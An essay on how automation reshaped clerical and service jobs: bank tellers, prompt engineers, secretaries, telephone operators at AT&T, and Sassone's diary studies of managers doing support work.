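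It isn't clear that the machines caused the new branches, either. Bessen's article doesn't mention deregulation, but the economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, notes that a wave of it also encouraged banks to open branches. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan credit deregulation and the mergers that followed with making the long expansion possible. By their account, branch numbers grew for nearly half a century before peaking in 2010, so the growth must have started before cash machines were common. Cheaper branches surely helped. But if the expansion was mostly due to changes in the law, tellers kept their jobs partly by luck that workers in other industries can't count on.

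Teller employment fell mostly after 2010. Tellers held about 608,000 jobs in 2006, when the official outlook was for growth about as fast as the average occupation. They held 560,000 in 2010 and 339,200 in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035. Oks counts only full-time tellers, whose number fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. The yearly figures in that series, available as FRED's *Employed full time*, are erratic (209,000 in 2017, then 240,000 in 2018), so small movements mean little. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30 percent. The estimates all show a decline but differ on its size.

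Oks blames the smartphone for the loss of teller jobs. Cash machines did some of the teller's work, but customers still visited branches. Once they could check a balance or deposit a cheque on a phone, most had little reason to visit. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, makes the same argument and reports that 36 percent of customers called the branch their main way of banking in 2007, but only 9 percent did in 2025. He adds that a law passed in 2000 helped make fully digital banking possible by giving electronic signatures the same legal force as ink ones.

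The timing mostly fits. Oks rules out the financial crisis as a cause because there were about as many full-time tellers in 2010 as in 2007. But the total number of teller jobs, full-time and part-time, fell by 8 percent between 2006 and 2010, when banking apps were new. The crisis may have started a decline that the phone then continued.

If the smartphone explanation is right, branches should also have closed where customers bank digitally, and they did. The United States has lost about 20,000 branches since the peak of more than 90,000. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), a working paper by Narayanan and colleagues, found that banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the areas where depositors were quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, and under 2 percent where depositors were less sensitive to rates. Households that shop around for rates also tend to be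 younger, better educated and quicker to adopt mobile banking. The paper found that the main driver of closures was how much profit a bank could make on local deposits. So the phone hurt branches both by replacing visits and by making it easier for customers to take their savings elsewhere.

Bank customers seem to have given up on branches by choice, at least until the pandemic, when banks closed more than 4,000 in a single year. Adams and Sherlund (2025) found in *Where's The Bank?* that the number of branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024, but the average distance to the nearest one grew by only 0.02 to 0.28 miles, depending on how built-up the area was. Most people who stopped visiting a branch still had one about as close as before.

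Branch closures account for only about half of the lost teller jobs. Since 2010 the number of branches has fallen by roughly 22 percent and the number of teller jobs by 39 percent, so the average remaining branch has about a fifth fewer tellers. Fewer customer visits probably explain part of that drop. Machines explain part of it too, and the Bureau expects newer cash machines to take over more tasks, such as issuing debit cards.

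Teller work has gone all four ways, in different proportions. Customers absorbed the work of depositing cheques when they began photographing them and sending the pictures to the bank. Cash machines mechanised the counting of notes. Video kiosks relocate tellers, who serve customers at several branches from one place by webcam, and call centres that answer questions about accounts do the same. Renaming is the least convincing of the four. The Burning Glass Institute found that only 4 percent of tellers move on to better-paid jobs such as loan officer, although banks liked to say that tellers had become part of the "relationship banking" team.

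Nobody counts the customers' time, but many of them probably saved some. According to Oks, a cash machine did in thirty seconds what took a human teller at least a few minutes, and using a phone saved the trip as well. But a manager who starts typing his own letters takes on work that someone else used to do after he dictated them.

Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing things makes their tasks irrelevant, and seldom when a machine merely does those tasks. This describes what happened to tellers well, though "irrelevant" is too strong, since somebody still has to deposit the cheque. Oks's conclusion is also hard to apply in advance. In 1990 few people could have said which invention would make the bank branch unnecessary. Asking, as Frey does, whether customers could do without tellers would at least have drawn attention to the branch visit.

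### The prompt engineer

A prompt engineer writes instructions that help a language model give better answers. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, the press called this the technology industry's hottest new job, paying up to $200,000 and requiring no programming. According to *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025), by May 2025 the job title was obsolete and writing prompts had become a skill that every worker needed.

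On this account, a job turned into a task within two years, which would make it a very fast case of absorption. People learned to write their own requests to language models. There was also some mechanisation, as the models got better at interpreting requests and could respond to unclear ones with questions, so careful wording mattered less.

There may have been hardly any prompt engineering jobs to absorb. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Fore that prompt engineer had never really taken off as a title. Searches for such roles on Indeed peaked in April 2023, but searches reflect interest in the job rather than how many people held it. Even in 2025, only about three in every thousand postings on the site mentioned generative AI, and postings for prompt engineers can only have been a fraction of those. If few people ever held the job, it can't really have become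 obsolete.

In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said he didn't expect people to be doing prompt engineering in five years. But in April 2025 he gave it as an example of an entirely new kind of job that would have been hard to imagine decades ago. He may have been thinking of the few specialists who did hold the title. For most people, writing prompts was a duty within some other job, like handling an executive's e-mail. Unlike e-mail, it was rarely a secretary's task first.

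## How long the decline took and what became of the workers

American office support work has been shrinking as a share of employment for more than forty years, but about one worker in fifteen still does it. By the definition in Deming's essay, its share fell from 12.7 percent in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2022.

Economists who define clerical work differently get higher figures. *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts office and administrative support at under 12 percent in 1950 and about 17 percent in 1980, and says it had returned to its 1950 level by 2019. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) gives 19.6 percent for 1980, using the 1970 census definitions, which counted mail carriers, bill collectors and teachers' aides as clerical workers.

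Some of the gap comes from a change in census categories. In 1980 the census moved 1.65 million cashiers from the clerical group to the sales group, although their work had not changed. About 97 million people had jobs that year, so this move alone lowered the clerical share by 1.7 percentage points.

The definition also affects how steep the decline looks. Deming's figures show a loss of nearly half, while the NBER's show a loss of about 30 percent if the 1950s level means about 12 percent. Both series peak in 1980.

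The figures for secretaries are easier to interpret. Just over 4 million Americans worked as secretaries in 1980, according to Hunt and Hunt. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants together fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, a loss of 40 percent in twenty years, or about 2.5 percent a year. The earlier decline was much slower, roughly half a million jobs in 24 years, but the later counts include administrative assistants, which may hide part of it. Either way, most of the decline came more than two decades after personal computers reached offices, and nearly all of it came before language models could have had much effect.

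An occupation can shrink by 2.5 percent a year without anyone being dismissed. If people work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, one in forty, or 2.5 percent, retires each year, and employers need only leave those posts empty. Employers did dismiss secretaries, as in the recession of the early 1990s, and they also went on hiring some. But in a decline this slow, many of the people who lose out are those who would otherwise have been hired, and records of the occupation don't include them.

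### What people expected in the 1980s

Forecasters in the 1980s disagreed about clerical jobs, and most were wrong. *Workers Face Office Automation*, an article in the left-wing science magazine *Science for the People*, quotes two of the forecasts. The US Department of Labor expected 4.8 million new clerical jobs by 1990, while the German technology company Siemens estimated that 40 percent of office work would be suitable for automation. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because people may keep doing a task for decades after a machine could do it.

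The pessimists went further than Siemens. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University modelled the effect of computers on employment up to 2000, assuming that word processors would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500 percent. Hunt and Hunt traced this number to a short, unsigned article in a trade journal, whose estimate was five times as optimistic as those in the other articles Leontief and Duchin cited. The number was also the low end of the range that Kleinschrod, the magazine editor who promoted word-processing centres, had predicted for such centres. David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology expected speech recognition and artificial intelligence to cut clerical employment in banks and insurance companies dramatically during the 1990s. The Hunts did not think anyone should base policy on a technology that had been "kicking around research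 labs since the 1950s".

They had several other objections. If computers made office work cheaper, prices would fall and customers would buy more of the services that depend on it. Products needed more information processing each year. The equipment cost money to buy and maintain, and it broke down. Word processing also encouraged people to ask for more drafts, which could use up the time it saved.

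To find out why clerical employment had grown, the Hunts divided the increase between 1972 and 1982, about 4.1 million jobs, into three parts:

- Total employment grew by 21.1 percent. If clerical jobs had simply kept pace, there would have been 3 million more of them.
- Clerical workers were concentrated in industries that grew faster than average, which added about 625,000.
- The share of clerical workers within industries rose, which added 466,000.

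Office automation should show up as a loss in the third part, but over the whole economy that part was a small gain. The Hunts admitted that 1982 was a recession year. Factories lay off production workers first in a recession, so the clerical share of the remaining workers rises even if nobody hires a clerk.

In finance, by contrast, which was probably the heaviest user of office technology, the clerical share of jobs fell. That alone would have removed 138,000 clerical jobs, but finance was growing so quickly that it still gained 743,000. The Hunts took this as a sign that growth would outweigh automation. It was also an early sign that an industry would lose clerical jobs if it automated and then stopped growing.

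They concluded that clerical employment would grow at or slightly below the average rate, and that the number of secretaries "will definitely increase". The number did not increase, and by 1994 the decline was well under way.

A larger study that year, the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), reached a similar view. In the worst case that its expert panel considered plausible, clerical jobs would still grow by 2 million, or 10.5 percent, by 1995, while total employment grew by 22.2 percent. The panel thought new machines would spread slowly and do less than their designers hoped, and that employers would mostly use them to improve services rather than cut staff. It warned that if companies put all the potential savings into cutting costs, the effect on employment could be severe. The forecast covered clerical work as a whole, so the fall in secretaries does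 not by itself refute it.

Two years later, Rob Kling, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine, was surprised to find that clerical jobs had risen from 5.5 percent of employment in 1900 to 21.7 percent in 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clerical Workers' Demise Exaggerated, Study Says*. He had expected computers to have substantially reduced clerical work. (His definition seems to have been even broader than the Hunts', as it included some sales workers.) Projections for Orange County, California, showed 36 percent more secretaries and 25 percent more typists in 1990 than in 1980.

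Kling's counts ran only from 1900 to 1980, and the 1990 numbers were estimates, so the figures could not show a decline that began in about 1980. The Hunts had data up to 1984 and noticed that the clerical share had stalled, but they could not tell whether the cause was the recession or something permanent. They did have one clear warning, a 23 percent fall in the number of typists between 1970 and 1980.

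Both sides also seem to have asked the wrong question about secretaries. Leontief and Duchin asked how much faster a typist would work with a word processor, and the Hunts replied that the gain would be smaller and that people would want more typing. Neither Leontief and Duchin's assumption nor the Hunts' objections to it allowed for the manager doing the typing. If he types his own letters, his secretary's typing speed doesn't matter, and more demand for letters doesn't help her. The pessimists were right that secretaries' jobs would decline, but they expected it too soon and for the wrong reason.

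### What happened to telephone operators

Employment totals show little about what happened to individual workers. A secretary who retires at 65 and one who loses her job at 45 both reduce the count by one. Telling them apart requires following individuals for years. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) does this for American telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s.

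An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. When the telephone company AT&T converted an exchange to dial service, callers got rotary-dial telephones, and each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that worked the switches at the exchange. In the terms of the previous section, this was mostly mechanisation, with a little absorption because the caller now had to dial.

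Telephone operators made up about 2 percent of working women in 1920, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Most operators were young, white and American-born, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Because turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

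Their method relies on AT&T having converted different cities to dial at different times. They collected the conversion dates from the company's archive and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the company usually converted everyone at once. Of these, 261 had converted by 1940. For each one, they measured how employment changed after the conversion and subtracted the change over the same years in similar cities that still had operators. The difference should be the effect of the dial.

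The comparison works only if AT&T did not choose cities where jobs were already plentiful. It mainly chose large cities, so the study compares cities of similar size. Local managers also had considerable influence over timing. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Before the conversions, employment had followed similar trends in the two groups of cities.

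After a conversion, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once. The share of young women working as operators fell by an estimated 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job did not fall (the estimated change was an increase of 0.03 points).

The best guess is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. A loss as large as the whole loss of operators' jobs is just inside that range, so the data can't exclude a modest loss.

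In the same study, the share of employed young women working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points, typists and secretaries by 0.5, and beauticians by 0.1. So roughly a third of the replacement jobs were in offices and more than half were in restaurants. Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. On average, young women's occupations paid about 1 percent less than before, and those of women under 21 paid about 2 percent less.

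Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new kinds of work for young women once more of them were looking for jobs. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that cities dominated by manufacturing recovered less well, as did cities converted during the Depression. New jobs replaced the old ones only where other employers were hiring, and in the 1920s offices were hiring typists in large numbers. A young woman who could not become a secretary in 1995 had to look for a different occupation that was growing.

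### Women who were already operators

Women who were working as operators when the dial arrived did worse. Historians usually cannot follow women from one census to the next because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got round this by using family trees on a genealogy website, where descendants had already linked the records. They could trace about 27,500 operators ten years later. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and family circumstances who had other jobs, and with operators in cities that had not converted to dial.

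Telephone operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators a decade later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and this drop in employment accounts for more than half of the jobs lost in that age group. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger women. Few displaced operators took another job in the telephone industry or worked a private switchboard in a hotel or hospital.

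Of those still working, about 10 percent had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. Their occupations paid around 5 percent less than those of comparable operators elsewhere.

These effects may look small for the loss of a whole career, partly because many of the women would have left anyway. Only 41 percent of the women in the sample, operators and neighbours together, were working ten years later. For an operator who had meant to stay, the loss was much greater than the average effect. The sample may also understate the harm. Descendants compile most family trees, and women who never had children were probably both harder to find and more likely to have made a career at the switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for differences visible in the first census, which could not include whether a woman later had children.

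In a small survey from the time, the US Women's Bureau questioned 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to dial telephones. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found other work, including ten in shops and eight in clerical jobs. The other 27, about a third, seem to have had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

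National totals would have hidden most of the decline in jobs for young women. The number of operators in the telephone industry fell only from 182,000 to 153,000 between 1930 and 1940. But the number who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose. Long-distance and emergency calls still needed operators, and this more complicated work went to experienced women, which left few openings for school leavers.

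Secretaries' jobs disappeared more gradually than telephone operators' jobs. AT&T could switch a city to dial in minutes once the equipment was ready, while managers took years to learn to type. Secretaries therefore had more time to retire, retrain or find another manager to work for, and those already in the job probably lost less than operators did. The effect on newcomers could have been just as large.

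### Why AT&T took ninety years

Inventors had mechanical switching by 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. In 1940 a speaker at a congressional hearing warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years, but AT&T did not replace its last local operators until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California.

In a companion paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why AT&T took so long to automate when it had plenty of money, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switching since the early 1900s. One reason is that the early equipment was no better or cheaper than operators. Their main explanation is that connecting calls was tied to almost everything else the company did. Its prices, billing, accounts, buildings and dealings with customers had all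 grown up around the operator. Preparing a city for the change usually took two or three years, because AT&T had to win regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out new telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories.

Once the company knew how to convert a city to dial service, whether it was worth doing depended on the city's size. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Operators in large cities had to pass calls between more and more switchboards, so the cost rose faster than the number of customers. Operators in small towns coped well. Dial service therefore spread as the equipment improved and towns grew, reaching 32 percent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

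AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have made it slower to automate than a company with competitors. Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation mattered less than this suggests, because regulators set prices according to how much the company had invested, which gave it a reason to buy expensive equipment. They also point out that some technologies spread quickly, such as hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted where it suited local conditions because it required few other changes.

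In general, a task is slow to automate when many other tasks depend on it. This fits secretaries quite well, since they lost the typing long before they lost the job of managing an executive's calendar. But this reasoning explains only why a machine is slow to replace a worker within a system, not how quickly people will stop using the system, as many bank customers stopped using branches.

### What employers wanted from the clerks who stayed

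Some of the best evidence on office workers in the computer age comes from job advertisements. In the paper that the NBER summarised, Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe studied about 8 million advertisements posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. They sorted the software mentioned in them into 69 categories, so that Microsoft Excel and Quattro Pro, for example, both counted as spreadsheets. They could then see when a firm in a particular area first asked its office support staff to use a new kind of software, and what else changed in its advertisements.

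When firms added software, they also asked for more education that year and in the next two. The jobs took in a wider range of tasks, including research and management as well as typing and data entry. In areas where employers adopted more software, college-educated women in office support earned about 3 percent more. Demand for office support workers without degrees fell. Overall, the software slightly raised local wages and employment.

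Yet the study found no drop in demand for traditional or lower-skill office tasks after firms adopted the software. Employers probably still needed these tasks done but now wanted graduates to do them, along with other work. If so, a clerk without a degree could lose her job even though somebody in the office was still filing and answering the telephone.

It is uncertain how much of this the software caused. The same firms had begun asking for more education before they adopted it, so they may already have been changing the jobs. The period also includes the aftermath of a deep recession, when employers could be choosy. And advertisements cover only jobs that employers still wanted to fill. A firm that let its secretary go and left the managers to type had no reason to advertise, so cases where other staff absorbed the work are largely missing from the data.

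Kling noticed something similar in the 1980s, but he said that better-educated clerical workers were doing more complicated work "for not significantly more pay". His findings and those of Dillender and Forsythe may both be right, since they cover different decades and use different methods, and a 3 percent gain is in any case small for a degree.

### Why accounting clerks' pay rose and inventory clerks' pay fell

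Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks then became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the difference depends on whether the machine takes over the easy part of a job or the hard part.

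Software took over much of an accounting clerk's arithmetic and copying of figures. The remaining work was harder, such as working out why two sets of accounts disagreed. Fewer people could do the job, so those who could were able to earn more. Computers also took over the hard part of an inventory clerk's job, which was keeping accurate stock records. Much of what remained was moving and shelving goods, which most people can do, so more people could take the job and its pay fell.

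This account predicts that pay and employment will often move in opposite directions. That helps explain why, in many clerical occupations where computers replaced routine work, pay rose as the number of jobs fell, even though one would expect the remaining clerks to be worth less. Autor and Thompson tested the idea on four decades of changes in American job descriptions and found that pay rose where automation removed the less expert tasks and fell where it removed the more expert ones.

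Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an office has two clerks on $15 an hour and two on $25, for an average of $20. If the employer lets the two lower-paid clerks go, the average rises to $25, although the other two earn the same as before. Some of the increase in a shrinking occupation may happen this way, and the average no longer includes the clerks who left.

Secretaries could fall on either side. A typist in a pool had one main skill, and a machine that let anyone produce a clean page made that skill much less valuable. An executive secretary was hired as much for her judgment as for her typing. Losing the typing left her with the harder part of the job, so the theory predicts fewer executive secretaries with higher pay. A secretary to several middle managers was in between. Her pay would depend on whether her employer replaced the typing with more responsible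 work, as Daggett's law firm did for Johanna Cancro, or gave her less to do.

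## Counting the time of the people who took over the work

When a company ends a secretary's job, the finance department can report exactly how much money it saved, but the accounts don't record the hours her managers then spend typing and filing.

The hours managers spend on a former secretary's work can easily cost more than she did. Suppose a secretary costs $25,000 a year and each of the five managers she serves costs $75,000, realistic figures for a large American company around 1990. Her salary would pay for a third of one manager's working year, or about 610 hours, which is roughly two hours and forty minutes a week for each of the five. If the managers spend longer than that on her old tasks, the company pays more for the work than it used to, even though its accounts show a saving of $25,000.

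Accountants leave these hours out because they count money spent, and the extra hours don't increase spending. *Defense Travel System* (2006), an audit of the US Defense Department's travel software by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example. The department expected the software to save $56 million a year, including $24.2 million in personnel costs at the Air Force and Navy. None of the services could show that it had fewer staff as a result. Defense officials who review such forecasts told the auditors that moving people to other duties was an "intangible" benefit, because it did not reduce spending. By the same logic, an hour that an officer has to spend booking a flight is only an intangible cost.

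Companies used similar accounting when they bought computers. Sassone (1988) wrote in *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems* that perhaps the most common way to justify a system was to compare its cost with the cost of whatever it replaced. A system that costs $100,000 a year breaks even if it replaces five clerks at $20,000 each. These figures are easy to find and explain to top management, but they leave out any work that the five clerks' colleagues have to pick up. Rittenhouse (1983) similarly complained in *Productivity assessment issues in office automation* that most studies counted only the hours of people who used the new equipment and ignored staff elsewhere whose work it disrupted.

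The phrase "shadow work", for support work that nobody counts, comes from the social critic Ivan Illich. His *Shadow-Work* (1980) used it much more broadly, for the unpaid work that an industrial economy needs people to do so that others can earn wages, such as most housework, shopping, commuting and cramming for exams. The journalist Craig Lambert narrowed it to unpaid jobs that people do for businesses and organisations. In Publishers Weekly's *Working for Free* (2015), he traces his interest to seeing a lawyer, who he thought earned at least $300,000 a year, scan and bag her own groceries.

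Office shadow work is usually paid. A manager who files his expenses during working hours earns a manager's salary while he does it, which is why it can be so expensive. If he does it at home in the evening, it is unpaid and takes up his own time.

*Where did all the secretaries and support staff go?* (2023), a Financial Times column published in the Irish Times, mentions someone who offered a junior colleague half the value of his expenses to submit them for him. It also quotes a public health consultant at a British local authority whose job had come to include finding computers for new staff and publishing job advertisements.

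Plenty of people prefer to book their own travel, as the column acknowledges, and Borin, the director of Stockholm University, has called self-administration at work a welcome development, provided the systems are good enough. The systems at Aarhus University in Denmark evidently weren't. Many employees there felt they were spending far too long on expense claims, and in 2021 the university began offering them individual help from finance staff on weekdays (Asmund-Hjorth, 2021). Complaints like these show that the work takes up employees' time, but not how much. Measuring that requires asking a whole office to record what it does all day.

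### What 1,719 office workers wrote down

Between 1985 and 1994, Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured how office employees spent their time. Large companies had brought him in to work out whether their computer systems were worth the money, but he came to think that the data on time mattered more. The studies, reported in *Office Productivity*, covered 20 departments of five American corporations: a manufacturer, a consumer products company, a financial services firm, a bank and an electric utility. The 1,719 employees included engineers, underwriters, bankers, lawyers and their support staff. They recorded their time in diaries against a fixed list of tasks.

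Sassone then sorted the tasks by the skill they required, assigning each to the lowest level of staff to whom it could reasonably be delegated. If a secretary could make the photocopies, photocopying counted as administrative support work, even when a vice president did it. He put time that produced nothing into a separate category, non-productive. This covered activities such as travel, waiting, walking to meetings and searching for information, rather than idleness. It also included "telephone tag", in which two people keep missing each other's calls.

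He called the resulting table a work profile matrix. Each row shows how one level of staff divided its time, in percent:

| Staff | People | Management work | Senior professional work | Junior professional work | Technical support work | Administrative support work | Non-productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 197 | 30 | 29 | 9 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Senior professionals | 550 | 4 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 19 | 12 |
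| Junior professionals | 336 | 2 | 7 | 52 | 5 | 18 | 16 |
| Technical support | 311 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 15 |
| Administrative support | 325 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 82 | 11 |

Sassone called the share of time people spend on work at their own level "intellectual specialization". It was 30 percent for managers and 82 percent for administrative support staff, with the other groups in between. He found the same pattern in most individual departments and suggested calling it the "law of diminishing specialization".

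In a 40-hour week, the average manager spent nearly six hours on administrative support work, and the average senior professional about seven and a half. Administrative staff did only about 54 percent of the administrative support work in these offices, while managers and professionals did 39 percent and technical staff did the rest. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* gives two examples from an earlier article by Sassone. Senior marketing staff at one company spent more than a day a week making presentation charts, and corporate bankers at a large bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

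Only a small part of managers' 70 percent was shadow work, though. Managers spent almost as much time on senior professional work as on management. An engineering manager who still does some engineering is not specialized in Sassone's sense, but he isn't doing a secretary's job. Technical and administrative support work together took up about 17 percent of managers' time.

All the managers in the table were first-line or middle managers. Sassone did not ask senior executives to keep diaries, but he interviewed some, and they seemed to do little work they could have delegated, because they had enough secretaries. Shadow work probably fell mainly on people who had once shared a secretary, which fits what happened with e-mail.

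### Restaffing a department of 91 people

To estimate what this cost, Sassone described a typical department, close to the average of the twenty, with 91 people and a payroll of $4.305 million including benefits.

Judging by the diaries, the department's managers and professionals spent about 406 hours a week on administrative support work. Their pay for that time comes to roughly $592,000 a year, more than the $450,000 cost of its entire administrative support staff of eighteen.

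Sassone then asked which mix of staff could do the same work most cheaply. He held the weekly hours fixed at 165 for management, 635 for senior professional work, 664 for junior professional work, 619 for technical support and 1,094 for administrative support. He also assumed that the department could reorganise so that people spent more time on work at their own level. Managers would spend 50 percent of their time on management, up from 27 percent, while senior professionals would spend 60 percent on senior professional work and administrative staff 90 percent on administrative work. Non-productive time would fall to 5 percent for everyone.

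This gives one requirement for each kind of work. A manager who spends half of a 40-hour week on management supplies 20 hours, and a senior professional who spends 5 percent supplies 2. If M is the number of managers and S the number of senior professionals, then 20M + 2S must be at least 165. The other four kinds of work have similar requirements. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds the numbers of staff that meet all five requirements at the lowest payroll.

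| | Cost per person | Staff at the start | Sassone's targets met | Same targets, but non-productive time unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $75,000 | 11 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Senior professionals | $60,000 | 28 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Junior professionals | $45,000 | 16 | 15.4 | 17.0 |
| Technical support | $35,000 | 18 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Administrative support | $25,000 | 18 | 25.5 | 27.1 |
| Total staff | | 91 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
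| Payroll | | $4.305 million | $3.631 million | $3.947 million |
| Saving | | | 15.7% | 8.3% |

On Sassone's assumptions, the department hires seven or eight more administrative workers, for about $188,000, and saves about $862,000 by employing fewer people at every other level. The net saving is $674,000 a year, or about $7,400 for each of the original 91 employees. With the same payroll, the department could do 18.6 percent more work of every kind.

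Most of the savings come from having five fewer managers and five fewer senior professionals. A department that hired the assistants and kept everyone else would spend more, and would gain only if its managers and professionals had something valuable to do with the extra time.

### How much of the saving to believe

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with each group's non-productive time kept at the level recorded in the diaries. The saving falls from 15.7 percent to 8.3 percent. If non-productive time instead falls to 5 percent and everyone otherwise divides the working day as before, the department saves 8.1 percent without adding any assistants. So about half of Sassone's headline figure comes from cutting non-productive time, regardless of who does the support work. He notes that the analysis doesn't require this cut, and that he included it because companies reorganising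 their offices typically aimed for one.

The 8.3 percent may be a little low, because assistants can reduce some non-productive time. A secretary who answers the telephone prevents much telephone tag, and one who knows the files saves her boss some searching. But e-mail also reduced telephone tag, without a secretary.

The targets are also optimistic. Sassone based them on the most specialized quarter of his departments, but he described them as stylized and knew of no real organisation with exactly those figures. If the department gets only halfway from its original division of time to the targets, and non-productive time stays the same, it saves a little under 5 percent, or about $200,000. That is still a meaningful saving for 91 people, but a new manager who moved five colleagues out of their jobs to get it might reasonably wonder whether it was worth the disruption.

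Keeping the work fixed is also a problem because Sassone's solution raises the number of people per manager from about seven to thirteen. He assumes that management still takes 165 hours a week in total, but it could take less, since fewer managers need less time to coordinate with each other, or more, since support staff need supervising too. He also assumes that a task takes the same time whoever does it, and that handing it over takes no time.

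The diaries could also be inaccurate, because people reported on themselves. A manager who wanted to look important might have recorded more planning and less photocopying, and one who hoped for an assistant might have done the opposite. In most of the studies, each level of staff had its own form, and the secretaries' form left out management tasks, which is partly why the bottom row of the matrix shows zero management work. An executive secretary who, like the one at Boeing, talked her boss out of a bad meeting would have had to record that work as something else.

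The "law" of diminishing specialization is also partly a result of the sorting rule, which assigns each task to the lowest level that could do it. There is no level below administrative support, so a secretary can't do work beneath her own level, but a manager can do work that belongs to any of the four levels below. Some of the difference between 82 percent and 30 percent would therefore appear in any office, however well staffed.

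The word "reasonably" in that rule matters most. If the marketing staff who spent a day a week on charts were just typing numbers into a graphics program, an assistant could have done it for less than half the cost. But people often work out what they want to argue while deciding what to put in a chart, and an assistant can't do that for them. Bankers' routine dealings with clients may also have kept the clients loyal. Sassone classified tasks from a list, which makes it hard to separate the tasks an assistant could have done from those that needed the professional. All twenty departments turned out to have too many managers or senior professionals and too few support staff. This could mean that the problem was very common, or that applying the rule would give the same result almost anywhere.

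The sample of 1,719 people in 20 departments is also less varied than it looks, because one bank supplied ten of the departments and a single engineering department supplied 476 of the employees. The companies were not randomly selected, since they came to Sassone for advice on computer systems. The saving is also his calculation, and he does not describe a department that restaffed itself in this way and then found its payroll lower.

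The finding that managers and professionals spent around a sixth of their time on administrative support work is much more reliable than the estimate that moving that work to lower-paid staff would save 15.7 percent of payroll. It would take a lot of misclassification to account for six or seven hours a week. The saving was probably nearer 5 or 8 percent, and smaller still if much of the work couldn't be handed over.

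### Why firms cut support staff anyway

It is strange that so many companies kept cutting assistants if having too few cost them money. Economists usually assume that firms find the cheapest mix of workers, and Sassone did too in 1988, when he recommended a method that valued people's time based on the staffing companies had chosen. By the time he finished the diary studies, he thought companies got the mix wrong year after year. He offered several hypotheses to explain this, based on what he saw and on talking to managers.

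One reason departments become top-heavy is that companies control the number of employees more closely than what they cost. In the typical department, cutting three administrative workers saves $75,000 and cutting three senior professionals saves $180,000, but both count as three posts. A manager told to cut three people will usually keep the professionals. When business improves and the manager can hire three people, he tends to choose professionals, because a department full of them has more prestige and its head can expect better pay. After a few rounds of cuts and hiring, the department is top-heavy, although nobody planned it.

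Computers made matters worse, because they cost far more than typewriters and filing cabinets. Many firms paid for them by cutting support staff, reasoning that computers would do some of the work and speed up the rest. The software did speed up typing, filing and making spreadsheets, but often not enough to make up for the lost staff, so managers and professionals had to do the remaining work.

Hiring freezes had a similar but slower effect. A company that didn't replace people who left still made routine promotions, so some professionals became managers and a few support workers became professionals. The promoted staff took on new duties, and fewer people remained to support them.

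When companies cut costs openly, managers gave reasons for starting with support staff. Some believed that support work would shrink along with the staff who did it. Others thought it mattered less than professional work and that the organisation could manage with less of it. Managers also pointed out that professionals are expensive to train and hard to replace, which is true, but that is a reason to avoid spending their time on filing.

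The belief that an organisation can do without the work is the easiest to test, because people notice when the work stops. *NIH Leadership Is Failing Early Career Researchers*, an opinion piece in The Scientist by a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, describes laboratories struggling to get supplies after the agency cut more than 1,300 employees, including purchasing and administrative staff. The writer is a union steward arguing against the cuts, but somebody still has to order the supplies if the experiments are to continue.

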